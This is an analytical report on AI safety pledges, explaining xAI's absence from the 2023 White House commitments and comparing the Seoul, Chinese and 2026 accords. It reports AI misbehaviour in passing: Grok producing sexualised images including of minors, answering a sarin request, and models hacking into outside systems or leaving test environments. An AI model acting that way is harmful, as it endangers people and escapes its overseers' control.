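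Some of the press nevertheless took the absence as a slight. Benzinga's *Elon Musk Preaches AI Regulations Left And Right, But Got Snubbed* noted that Musk had also been absent from a White House meeting with four AI chief executives in May and another with technology leaders in June. But the article cited no official, and Mark Zuckerberg's company, Meta, signed in July even though he had missed both meetings too. According to Fortune (2023), an official told reporters that the May meeting was "focused on companies currently leading in the space". xAI would not have qualified by that standard, since Musk had not yet announced it.

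xAI's late start is a weaker explanation for its absence in September 2023. It still had no product, but by then the administration was accepting companies that were not mainly model developers. Signing might also have required more of xAI than it later did of Apple. The September scope clause compared a new model with the best one its maker had already produced, and xAI had produced none. Grok 1 would therefore presumably have been covered, and xAI would have had to red-team it and publish a report on it. That might have been a reason to decline, but there is no evidence that anyone invited xAI to sign.

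By July 2024 xAI was an established developer. It had released Grok 1 in November 2023 and two more versions in the spring of 2024, according to AI Tools Directory's *Grok 4*. Its late start therefore can't explain why it still hadn't signed. But Apple was the only company to join then, so xAI did not miss a general round of recruitment. Its absence would be surprising only if officials were trying to sign up every important developer, and there is little sign that they were.

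### What xAI did agree to

On 21 May 2024, two months before Apple signed the White House commitments, xAI accepted a shorter version of them. It was one of the sixteen developers that agreed to the Seoul commitments, which the UK government announced in *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. In the text preserved in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies affirm a list of "current best practices" that covers the same eight subjects as the White House commitments, in the same order and often in the same words. Of these two agreements, Apple joined only the White House one and xAI only the Seoul one.

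The shorter version omits most of the detail, including the hazards red-teamers should look for and the promise to protect children. It applies only to frontier models, which the text defines as those that "match or exceed" the most advanced models' capabilities.

In other respects, the Seoul commitments were stricter than the White House ones. Each company had to publish a safety framework, set thresholds above which a severe risk would be intolerable, and withhold a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds. Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, welcomed the commitments as a foundation for "concrete domestic regulation".

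xAI also made an agreement with the Biden administration itself. In March 2025 Ben Buchanan, by then a former White House adviser, mentioned on a podcast that the US AI Safety Institute had a memorandum of understanding with xAI. Sources told Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* that the two sides had negotiated and signed it under Biden. It was probably signed after August 2024, when NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* described similar memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI as the first of their kind.

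The institute's memoranda cover voluntary cooperation on research, testing and evaluation. xAI's memorandum, unlike the other two, was never announced, and Axios could not determine whether the company had let the institute test Grok. Neither xAI nor NIST, the institute's parent agency, immediately responded to questions. The relationship was awkward by then because the institute feared cuts from DOGE, the government cost-cutting drive associated with Musk.

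The arrangement became public, and somewhat clearer, under President Trump. On 5 May 2026 the institute, now renamed CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* sets out the main terms:

- CAISI can evaluate models before their public release and again afterwards.
- Evaluators from other parts of government may take part, and testing can happen in classified settings.
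- The agreements also cover research and the sharing of information.

Developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or no safeguards, so it can examine capabilities that safeguards might block in the public version. This access is more intrusive than the red-teaming commitment companies made to the White House, which let each company choose its own outside experts. But NIST did not mention any duty to publish the results or to delay a model that did badly.

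Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* counted five major American developers in the programme, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which had renegotiated their 2024 agreements. Meta and Amazon, both in the first cohort, were not among the five. CAISI had no permanent basis in law, so a future administration could presumably drop the programme as easily as this one had renamed it. Microsoft issued a statement about the value of testing. xAI did not respond to a request for comment, according to California Insider's *Google, Microsoft, xAI Will Allow Government to Vet New AI Models*.

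xAI has also signed part of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and it joined the accord with President Trump in September 2026.

### The safety framework and its missed deadline

The Seoul commitments gave xAI a task with a date: to publish its safety framework by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. xAI published an eight-page draft that month and promised an updated version within three months. (Some accounts, including the TechCrunch article quoted in 512 Pixels' *xAI Has Failed to Publish Final Version of Its Safety Policy*, wrongly place the draft's release at the Seoul summit, nine months earlier.)

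The Midas Project, a watchdog group, found that most of the companies, including xAI, had not fully kept the Seoul promise (Journal of Cyber Policy, *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*, 2025). xAI then missed its own deadline of 10 May (Çelebi, *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, 2025). The final version of its Risk Management Framework (xAI, 2025) is dated 20 August, six months after the French summit.

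It contained two numerical conditions for releasing a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for dangerous biological or chemical information. The model also had to be dishonest in fewer than half the cases on MASK, a test that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie.

AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* (2025) called these thresholds nearly meaningless. It argued that a 50% limit on dishonesty was far too high, and that a model's readiness to lie on instruction reveals little about whether it would pursue goals of its own. xAI had also dropped the draft's example thresholds for tests of dangerous capabilities. Grok 4, its best model at the time, scored well above the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks.

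About a week later xAI announced a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. In the model's safety report, xAI argued that the result was not a serious concern because people would use the model for programming, not as a general assistant. It also pointed out that the model had weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4. These are reasonable arguments about risk, but the framework made no exception for coding models. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, told The Information that xAI was breaking its policy and "trying to do so quietly". If he is right that the test measures little of importance, the breach is weak evidence that the model was dangerous, but better evidence of how seriously xAI took its own limits.

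xAI kept both limits in December 2025, in a revised framework that it presented as complying with California's SB 53. In the next version, xAI (2026), which took effect on 30 June, the numbers are gone. xAI refers there to thresholds and "risk tiers" without stating what they are, although the Seoul text expects that people should be able to assess whether a company has crossed its thresholds.

The June framework is stronger in some other ways. xAI promises a full risk assessment at least once a year and describes several defences against the use of its models in cyberattacks. In December it had relied on training and instructing the models to refuse. The loss of the numbers still matters because SB 53 requires the largest developers to follow their own safety policies, and a policy without numbers is harder to break, though that may not be why xAI removed them.

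### Safety reports for Grok 4 and later models

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, according to Microsoft's *Grok 4*, without the kind of safety report that the sixth White House promise called for. Had xAI signed, either version of the scope clause would probably have covered the model, which the company described as setting new records on difficult benchmarks. It had in any case made a similar promise about public reporting at Seoul.

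xAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether a report existed. Hendrycks denied that the company had skipped safety testing and said it had run "dangerous capability evals", but he gave no details of the results. Samuel Marks, a researcher at the rival developer Anthropic, called the lack of reporting "reckless".

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, six weeks after the release. The White House commitments set no deadline for reports, and Google and OpenAI had also released models before the accompanying documents, so a signatory could have been this late without clearly breaking its word. But the delay had a cost, because people were using Grok 4 in the meantime without knowing how xAI had tested it.

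Users soon found that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering political questions. xAI explained that because the model had no opinion as an AI, it would look up what the company or Musk had said. The company changed the model's instructions and posted the details online. Shortly before this, an earlier version of Grok had praised Hitler, for which xAI apologised.

AI Lab Watch found that Grok 4 had no meaningful safeguards at launch and that, even after xAI's report described new ones, the model for a time still answered a direct request for instructions on making the nerve agent sarin. The first version of the report named the UK AI Security Institute as an outside tester. xAI removed the name a day or two later without announcing the change, but kept the claim that third-party tests had found Grok 4 to be worse at hacking than a human professional.

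Microsoft, a signatory that sells access to Grok 4, reported that the model was "less aligned" in its own evaluations than others it offered through the same service. Grok 4 had a higher risk of producing harmful content and scored lower on resistance to jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards.

xAI has since published reports more regularly. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) came out within days of the Grok 4 report, and xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) followed in September. The September 2023 scope clause probably would not have required either one, since neither model seems to have been stronger than Grok 4. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers malicious use, loss of control and manipulation, as well as help with weapons and cyberattacks. On severe risks, this is more than Apple had published by the end of 2024, even though Apple had signed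 the White House commitments and xAI had not.

xAI's record on model weights is harder to judge. In its December 2025 framework it listed encryption, access controls based on staff roles and monitoring for unauthorised transfers, which are close to what the third White House promise asked for. It claimed that its security could stop a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical model information. xAI had made the same claim in its August framework, and AI Lab Watch found it implausible, partly because Musk himself said the following week that an engineer had downloaded the company's entire code repository. Code is not the same as weights, but the third promise was specifically concerned with insiders.

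### Sexual images made with Grok

The most serious complaints about xAI concern generated images. The OECD's *xAI's Grok Chatbot Generates Harmful Content Amid Lax Safety Controls* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that Grok produced over a million sexualised images, some involving minors. The entry is an AI-generated summary of news coverage, so the figure warrants some caution. NBC News separately reported that Grok and xAI's image tool, Imagine, had produced sexual deepfakes of real people, according to eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns*.

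xAI's acceptable use policy already prohibited the sexualisation of children. Ashraf (2026), in *Grok Attributes Surge In Sexual Images To Lapse In Safeguards*, reported an explanation that safeguards had lapsed and that xAI was urgently fixing them. But this explanation came from Grok, and a chatbot's output is poor evidence of what went wrong inside the company.

The OECD entry cites former employees who criticised management for weakening safety measures, reportedly with Musk's encouragement. In June 2026 a former engineer, Devin Kim, sued xAI, alleging that it fired him in September 2025 for raising concerns about Grok, shortly before he was due to present them to the company's leaders (Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026)). New Mexico has since sued Musk, xAI, X and SpaceX, alleging that Grok made sexual images of real children in the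 state and that the defendants ignored staff warnings (MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026)).

Signing the White House commitments probably would not have prevented any of this. The promise that deals most directly with images is to mark them as AI-generated, and a marked image of this kind is still harmful. Red-teaming for misuse might have exposed the problem, but only in models the commitments covered. The commitments do not mention sexual images of adults.

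The White House promise to protect children is more relevant. It applied to signatories regardless of what they were building, and the Seoul text left it out, so signing would have added to what xAI had already promised. But the promise was too vague to require much. At most, a signature might have given the Federal Trade Commission one more public promise to cite in a deception case.

### Refusal, no invitation or lateness

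Of the possible explanations for xAI's absence, refusal has the least evidence. None of the coverage identifies an official who approached xAI or an executive who turned the White House down. Musk publicly applauded the administration's AI safety efforts in 2023, according to Benzinga, and had signed an open letter calling for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. xAI later accepted commitments on the same eight subjects at Seoul and signed a memorandum with Biden's AI safety institute.

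xAI's behaviour after Seoul suggests that fear of scrutiny was not what kept it out of the 2023 commitments. It signed the Seoul commitments, delivered its framework late, and exceeded one of its own limits within about a week of publishing the final version. The 2023 commitments had no monitor and no penalty, so a company this relaxed about its promises had little to fear from signing them.

xAI may have been willing to make safety promises but unwilling to appear at a Biden White House event, or officials may not have wanted to give Musk the publicity. The unannounced memorandum is consistent with both explanations, but the administration may also simply have run out of time to announce it.

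xAI's late start is almost certainly enough to explain its absence from the July 2023 commitments. In September, officials could have invited xAI but most likely didn't, because it had announced itself only two months earlier and had nothing on the market. After that, probably neither side pursued the matter, and once xAI had signed at Seoul, the White House commitments would have added little to what it had already promised. This last explanation is the least certain, and a credible report that xAI turned down an approach from officials after releasing Grok 1 would overturn it.

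## Developers outside the United States

Every company on the White House list was American until September 2023, when Canada's Cohere and Britain's Stability AI signed alongside six American companies. Foreign companies could therefore join, at least if they came from close allies. No other foreign developer did, although several made very similar promises elsewhere within a year.

### How Cohere and Stability AI may have come to sign

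The White House called the second cohort "eight leading AI companies" and did not explain how it chose them. The most likely reason it included two foreign companies is that both had close business ties to the United States. In June 2023 Cohere raised money from investors including Nvidia and Salesforce's venture arm, and Nvidia and Salesforce both signed the commitments on the same day as Cohere. Stability AI's backers included the American venture firms Coatue and Lightspeed. A company with American investors and customers is easy for officials to find and has some reason to care about its standing in Washington.

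These ties may have led to an invitation, but that is only an inference. Diplomatic contact is a weaker explanation, because the administration consulted France, Germany, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) about the commitments as well as Canada and Britain, and no developer from the first four countries signed.

Neither company's later record stands out from those of the American signatories. Wang and colleagues gave both of them, and most of the other companies on the list, zero for protecting model weights.

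### Developers in allied and friendly countries

At least six well-known developers outside the United States were absent from the commitments. They were the start-ups Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, the South Korean companies Samsung and Naver, and, in the UAE, the technology group G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, a government-funded research centre.

It is unclear whether the White House approached any of these developers. Officials were consulting foreign governments and could have reached the companies fairly easily through them, but consulting a government on the text is different from inviting its companies to sign it.

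Mistral's absence, like xAI's, can be explained by how new the company was. Founded in April 2023, it released its first model on 27 September, fifteen days after the White House announced the second cohort. That doesn't explain the absence of the Technology Innovation Institute, which had released its Falcon models earlier that year, or Aleph Alpha, which was selling language models before ChatGPT came out. The best guess is that the administration was recruiting companies that mattered in the American market and considered few others.

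Five of the six accepted similar promises in Seoul in May 2024, so it seems unlikely that they refused the White House commitments on principle. The sixth, Aleph Alpha, was missing from both lists, but that doesn't show whether anyone asked it to join either one.

### The Seoul list and the G7 code

Britain and South Korea, which ran the Seoul summit, wanted an international list. The UK government's announcement highlighted the signatures from China and the UAE. Seven of the sixteen original signatories were based outside the United States, according to the home countries given in TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit*. Of those seven, only Cohere had signed the White House commitments.

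The table compares the two lists for the main foreign developers. Its last column covers a separate set of commitments that a Chinese industry alliance organised in December 2024.

| Developer | Home | White House commitments | Original Seoul list | Chinese commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere | Canada | Yes | Yes | – |
| Stability AI | Britain | Yes | No | – |
| Mistral | France | No | Yes | – |
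| Aleph Alpha | Germany | No | No | – |
| Samsung | South Korea | No | Yes | – |
| Naver | South Korea | No | Yes | – |
| G42 | UAE | No | Yes | – |
| Technology Innovation Institute | UAE | No | Yes | – |
| Zhipu | China | No | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek | China | No | No | Yes |
| Alibaba | China | No | No | Yes |
| Baidu | China | No | No | Yes |
| Moonshot | China | No | No | No |

Stability AI's absence from the Seoul list is a little odd, because the company had already made the earlier promises to a foreign government, and its own government helped to organise Seoul and draw up the list.

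Mistral, Samsung and the others that signed only at Seoul made comparable safety promises to other governments, so their absence from the White House list is almost no evidence of whether they were willing to make such promises.

On 7 February 2025, three days before the next summit opened in Paris, MLex (2025) reported that the UK government had updated the list to include significantly more Chinese companies. MiniMax, a start-up backed by Alibaba and Tencent, appears to have been one of the additions.

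The G7 governments published a looser code of conduct for developers of advanced AI on 30 October 2023, the day Biden signed his executive order. The administration had already presented its own commitments as complementing this work, which Japan was leading. A company can follow the code without a government inviting it or announcing its name.

In February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, opened a reporting scheme for the code. Developers answer a standard set of questions about how they identify and manage risks, and the OECD publishes the answers. The scheme lets outsiders compare companies' claims on the same points, and it is open to developers beyond the G7 countries. The White House commitments never had a similar scheme. But the answers are the companies' own accounts, so the scheme helps with disclosure much more than with verification.

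### Chinese developers and the White House

The evidence on Chinese companies is better for the Seoul commitments than for the White House ones. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, writes that the creators of the Seoul commitments approached Chinese companies before the summit because they realised how much those companies' support would matter. Zhipu was the only Chinese company that had signed by the time the summit opened. Singer does not think the others necessarily lacked interest, but he doesn't explain why they hadn't signed. He describes no similar approach by the White House.

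The White House probably never invited Chinese companies to sign. China was not among the twenty governments that the administration consulted, and the United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022. The commitments would also have been awkward for both sides. Signatories promised to share information about dangerous capabilities with governments and to protect their unreleased models from theft, and American officials were as worried about Chinese spies as about anyone else. Baidu probably would not have made those promises at a White House ceremony, and Biden's staff probably would not have wanted it there. This is inference, but it seems much more likely that Chinese companies were not asked than that they refused.

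Chinese developers also had obligations at home under rules issued in July 2023, which require companies to register chatbots and image generators before offering them to the public. *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing-based safety organisation Concordia AI, counted 302 registered systems by the end of 2024. It compared the process to a licensing regime, with tests for content, discrimination and other domestic concerns. Registration is a firmer constraint than any voluntary pledge, but it has a different purpose, so a model could pass a test for politically unacceptable answers and still help someone plan a cyberattack.

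### The Chinese industry's own commitments

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). They included most of the country's best-known developers: Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine. The state-owned telecoms groups China Mobile and China Telecom also signed, the latter through its AI subsidiary. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, did not sign.

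China's industry ministry guides the alliance, and a think tank within the ministry, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), announced the commitments. Singer argues that this backing gives them extra weight, because an earlier pledge from the alliance contributed to binding Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The new commitments may therefore be an early draft of regulation too.

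The signatories made six promises, which overlap unevenly with the eight White House commitments. CAICT and its partners revised the text in July 2025, and the table includes those changes.

| White House promise | Closest Chinese promise | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Red-team models before releasing or updating them | No outside testers; no mention of weapons or cyberattacks |
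| Information sharing | None in 2024; exchange of experience and best practice from 2025 | No promise to warn other companies or governments of specific dangers |
| Security of model weights | Protect training data, user data and infrastructure | No mention of weights |
| Rewards for outside reports | Companies probe their own infrastructure for weaknesses | No bounties or prizes |
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | None | Missing altogether |
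| Public reporting | Disclose capabilities, suitable uses, limitations and risks | No promise to publish safety test results |
| Research on societal risks | Study bias, discrimination and loss of control; protect privacy | No mention of children; bias and discrimination dropped in 2025 |
| Work on large public problems | Develop AI that helps with society's "most pressing challenges" | Very similar; public education added in 2025 |

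The largest gap concerns severe misuse. The Chinese text has no counterpart to the White House's list of hazards for red-teamers to look for. The Chinese signatories promised to focus their tests on a model's reasoning and decision-making, and on its performance in fields such as healthcare, finance and law. Those tests are useful, but they mostly measure whether a model is reliable for honest users.

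The lack of a commitment on watermarks matters less because China has regulated deepfakes separately. The lack of one on model weights is also less surprising, since several of these companies publish their weights.

The Chinese commitments go further than the American ones in two respects. First, they have no scope clause, so signatories promised to red-team their models in general, including small ones and updates. Second, companies promised to "adopt appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives", which none of the eight White House promises directly addresses. Each company can decide which measures are "appropriate" and, under another promise, which baselines for risk are "realistic".

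Singer thinks the Seoul commitments directly inspired the Chinese text, which closely resembles them and uses identical wording in places. But the Chinese text lacks their central feature, the limits beyond which a company must not release a model. He suggests that such limits looked too restrictive when Beijing wanted to show it was encouraging the industry.

The 2025 revision partly filled the gap on misuse. The version reproduced by Secrss, a Chinese cybersecurity news site, includes a promise to assess and prevent the abuse of AI in "high-risk scenarios". Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on that year's World AI Conference noted that the text does not define these risks. By then five more companies had signed: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the cybersecurity firms Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, and the telecoms equipment maker ZTE. None of them is a leading developer of general-purpose models,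 and Moonshot still had not signed.

### Whether Chinese companies have kept their promises

CAICT began collecting examples of compliance in March 2025 and had published short summaries of 43 practices by July. Concordia AI found the summaries fairly generic, with little insight into what any particular company was doing. CAICT also planned to follow up through further disclosure and testing. The summaries are thin evidence, but they are more than the White House gathered from its own signatories.

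The Seoul commitments are easier to check because each company had to publish a safety framework. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, written after the July 2025 conference, found that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments and described compliance elsewhere as patchy.

The same article reported that DeepSeek was conspicuously absent from the second round of the Chinese commitments. This does not necessarily mean that DeepSeek was retreating, because it may have had nothing new to sign. The revised text describes the commitments as an initiative of a national network of research institutions, not as a document that companies signed afresh, and Concordia AI counted the five new signatories as additions to the original seventeen.

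The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that was not among the seventeen signatories, has come closer to the Seoul model than any other Chinese organisation. In July 2025 it published a framework with Concordia AI that set red lines for dangers including cyberattacks, biological weapons and self-replication. In a companion report, researchers tested 18 leading models against those limits. So Chinese companies fall short of the Seoul model even though Chinese researchers know how to do this work.

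The *AI Safety Index* (2025) from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, placed Zhipu (under its newer name, Z.ai), DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud well behind the top three companies, in the same lower group as Meta and xAI. Meta had signed the White House commitments and xAI had not, so companies with quite different sets of signatures had similar weaknesses, including poor disclosure of risk assessments and incomplete safety frameworks. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that companies were publishing and updating frameworks, but the five developers named in that finding were all American.

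Some developers have shown signs of caution more recently. In autumn 2026 Concordia AI reported that Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in stages, that Moonshot had restricted the use of Kimi for hacking, and that ByteDance had a new safety department. The staged release and the hacking restrictions address severe misuse more directly than anything in the 2024 text. Moonshot was not listed as a signatory to the Chinese commitments as of July 2025, which suggests that pledges are not the only reason for these companies' caution.

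### Why the Chinese absence matters more in 2026

In 2023 the missing Chinese signatures did little to weaken the White House commitments, because all the models the White House listed as the frontier came from first-cohort companies and Chinese developers were still catching up. According to Stanford HAI's policy brief *Beyond DeepSeek*, many Chinese laboratories initially built on Llama, a model from Meta, one of the signatories. Llama is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run its trained parameters.

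By mid-2026 the position was very different:

- In June, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 drew attention for matching the agentic abilities of models such as Anthropic's Opus 4.8, meaning the ability to carry out tasks over many steps, as reported in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).
- On 16 July Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Within a day it had replaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a popular ranking for front-end coding, a first for a Chinese model, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026).

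A model can lead in front-end coding, which produces the part of a website or app that users see, while trailing in other skills. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* put GLM-5.2 a few months behind the best American models. Chan's Brookings Institution explainer, *Why Washington fears China's open source AI*, described Kimi K3 as almost as good as the best from Anthropic or OpenAI. With a lag of only a few months, a capability that worries officials in an American model today could be available for anyone to download before the next round of pledges is ready.

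Chan describes open models as "overwhelmingly dominated" by Chinese companies. Tech Policy Press' *Will China crack down on open weight models* recounts how DeepSeek's release, followed by Alibaba's widely adopted Qwen models, put Chinese technology into workflows around the world. It says American companies, by contrast, keep even their older models closed.

The availability of capable models from companies that didn't sign weakens the White House commitments, even if every signatory keeps them fully. In 2023 almost anyone who wanted a top model had to use one from a signatory. In 2026 a business or a criminal can get most of the same capability without using a signatory's model. The commitments still constrain the companies that made them, but they cover fewer of the ways a dangerous capability could reach the public.

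Moonshot is the clearest case because it was absent from the White House list, the original Seoul list and the Chinese list as it stood in July 2025. If it had signed the September 2023 version of the White House commitments, they would presumably have covered Kimi K3, because it was the strongest model the company had produced. Moonshot would then have had to red-team the model for the listed hazards and publish a report on the model.

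### What a pledge can do about a model anyone can download

A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, improve the safeguards and switch the model off. It can no longer do any of this once other people have the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight policy, stresses that others can retrain a released model to get past its safeguards and that nobody can then contain it. The Next Web makes the same point about GLM-5.2, which it found to be much further behind the frontier on safety than on capability.

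A pledge by the developer therefore has to do most of its work before publication. Some of the White House promises would still help. Red-teaming can reveal a dangerous capability while the company can still hold the model back, and a public report can warn the businesses that build on it. Others lose much of their force:

- The promise to protect weights covers only unreleased ones, so it ends when the developer publishes them.
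- A reward for finding a flaw is worth less when the developer cannot repair the copies that people have already downloaded.
- Users can often remove or bypass a watermark if they control the software that adds it.

The testing also has to be harsher. If users can remove a model's refusals, the developer has to test what the model can do without them, or it will underestimate the risk.

Developers can try to make the weights themselves safer. The Centre for Future Generations' *Can open weight models ever be safe* discusses tamper-resistant designs and "unlearning", which tries to erase dangerous knowledge from a trained model. Critics have found that these methods either damage useful abilities or fail to stop people determined to get around them. The Centre thinks it is too early to dismiss them and wants more investment. For now, developers could promise to try these methods but couldn't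 guarantee that they would work.

The commitments differ most on the decision to publish. *Beyond the Binary* proposes releasing models in tiers, with full openness only when there is credible evidence that the developer can manage the risks. The Seoul commitments come fairly close to this, because a company must withhold a model if it cannot keep severe risks below its own limits. The White House asked for much less. Its September announcement calls it vital that weights be released "only when intended and when security risks are considered", so a company can consider the risks and then publish anyway. Meta signed the White House commitments and kept releasing Llama models. Signing the same text would probably not have stopped the Chinese developer Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3.

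Pledges by other companies could cover part of the gap. Hardly anyone can run a model with 2.8 trillion parameters on their own computer, so many users will rent access through a cloud provider, which can test the model and monitor its use. *Red Lines*, a set of proposals to the US government, recommends that the Commerce Department write security testing practices for cloud companies that host models from untrusted developers. It also suggests official security alerts about Chinese systems, a classified programme to attack and test them, and monthly meetings with allies.

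Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which run the largest cloud services, all signed the White House commitments. But neither version of the scope clause makes clear whether the model-specific promises cover models that a signatory hosts but did not develop. A new pledge for hosts could settle this without any Chinese company's agreement. It would work best for ordinary customers and worst for well-funded groups with their own hardware, which officials worry about most.

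The Chinese government has more influence than any pledge over whether Chinese models are published. Tech Policy Press concludes that Beijing did not see the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. The day after Kimi K3 came out, President Xi Jinping urged an audience in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", though he also warned about AI's advance in the same speech. China has since introduced export controls on AI. In October 2026 Concordia AI described them as "not the end of open weight", but they show that Beijing could restrict future releases.

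### The US–China channel for AI incidents

If Beijing has the most influence over Chinese releases, talks between the US and Chinese governments may matter more than further company signatures. So far the talks have produced little. After a three-day summit in Washington, Xi and President Trump agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents, which their governments announced on 26 September 2026. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, although analysts valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

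Such a channel could help if, for example, a model from one country were used in a serious attack on the other and both governments needed to know quickly what had happened. But it deals with trouble that has already started and does not commit either country's developers to test models before release, which was an aim of the White House, Seoul and Chinese commitments.

Trump did not want to go much further. On the day of the announcement he told reporters, "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot", according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). Three days later, the day he and the heads of six American companies signed the 2026 accord, he said that working with Xi on governing AI would hurt American companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*.

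A weakness in his argument is that the American lead does not protect anyone from a Chinese model that is already free to download. The argument is more persuasive against sharing technical secrets, which a common testing standard would not necessarily require.

The two presidents repeated their positions in November at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Xi gives up little by saying this while his government lets companies publish their strongest models, but American officials can test his position by asking whether Beijing would accept common checks before the next release.

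## The September 2026 accord and its different list of signatories

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary agreement on AI safety at a White House lunch. All of the companies except xAI had signed the White House commitments under Biden. Eleven of the sixteen earlier signatories, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, did not sign the new agreement.

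The press has used two names for the agreement. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies, the occasion and the four main steps all match, so these are clearly the same document. The second name may come from a heading or an earlier draft, but that is a guess. The first name is better because the White House was calling it "the Accord" by December.

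"Super intelligence" here is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, rather than AI that surpasses human ability. He ordered federal agencies to adopt the term on the day of the lunch.

### The four layers of control

The text fits on one page, with a second for the signatures. According to Mascellino, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of controls and audits:

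1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and they should stop models from hacking or entering computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
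4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the staff running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The line about hacking reflects events in the preceding months. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

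The four layers resemble the way large listed companies check their accounts, with internal controls, internal audit, an outside auditor and an audit committee. But financial auditors follow detailed standards that the companies they audit don't write. The AI companies have agreed only to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. Until those standards exist, each auditor will probably have to judge a company against controls that the company designed.

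The accord calls for more oversight than the 2023 commitments did. Those commitments required outside experts to help red-team new models, but they did not require an outsider to assess the company's controls as a whole, and they gave boards no role. The accord also covers models while they are still in training.

The accord is much narrower in other respects. None of its four layers matches the earlier promises on watermarks, rewards for outside reports, the protection of model weights or research on societal risks. The most important omission is public reporting. The auditors report to the board, and a company could follow all four layers without publishing anything about its models. Wang and colleagues could score the 2023 signatories from public documents, but anyone trying to score the accord's signatories the same way might find very little published evidence.

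The signatories face no penalties. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball found no enforcement mechanism. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse of AI. Duball noticed that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, the agency with the most plausible legal route against a company that breaks a public promise. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes the accord's text, which leaves room for firmer rules: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations".

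### How Zuckerberg's draft became the accord

*How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the accord to a conversation at a state dinner for President Xi on 24 September, where Meta's Mark Zuckerberg sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives. According to *Zuckerberg drafted Trump's AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign* (Stan, 2026), Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Nvidia's Jensen Huang and sent round a draft before the lunch, and Huang helped to gather support among the guests. Politico's reporters confirmed the account with five people familiar with the meeting, two of whom said that Huang and administration officials had helped to shape the text. Meta declined to comment to Politico.

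Only five days passed between the dinner and the signing, compared with about three months of talks before the first cohort signed in 2023.

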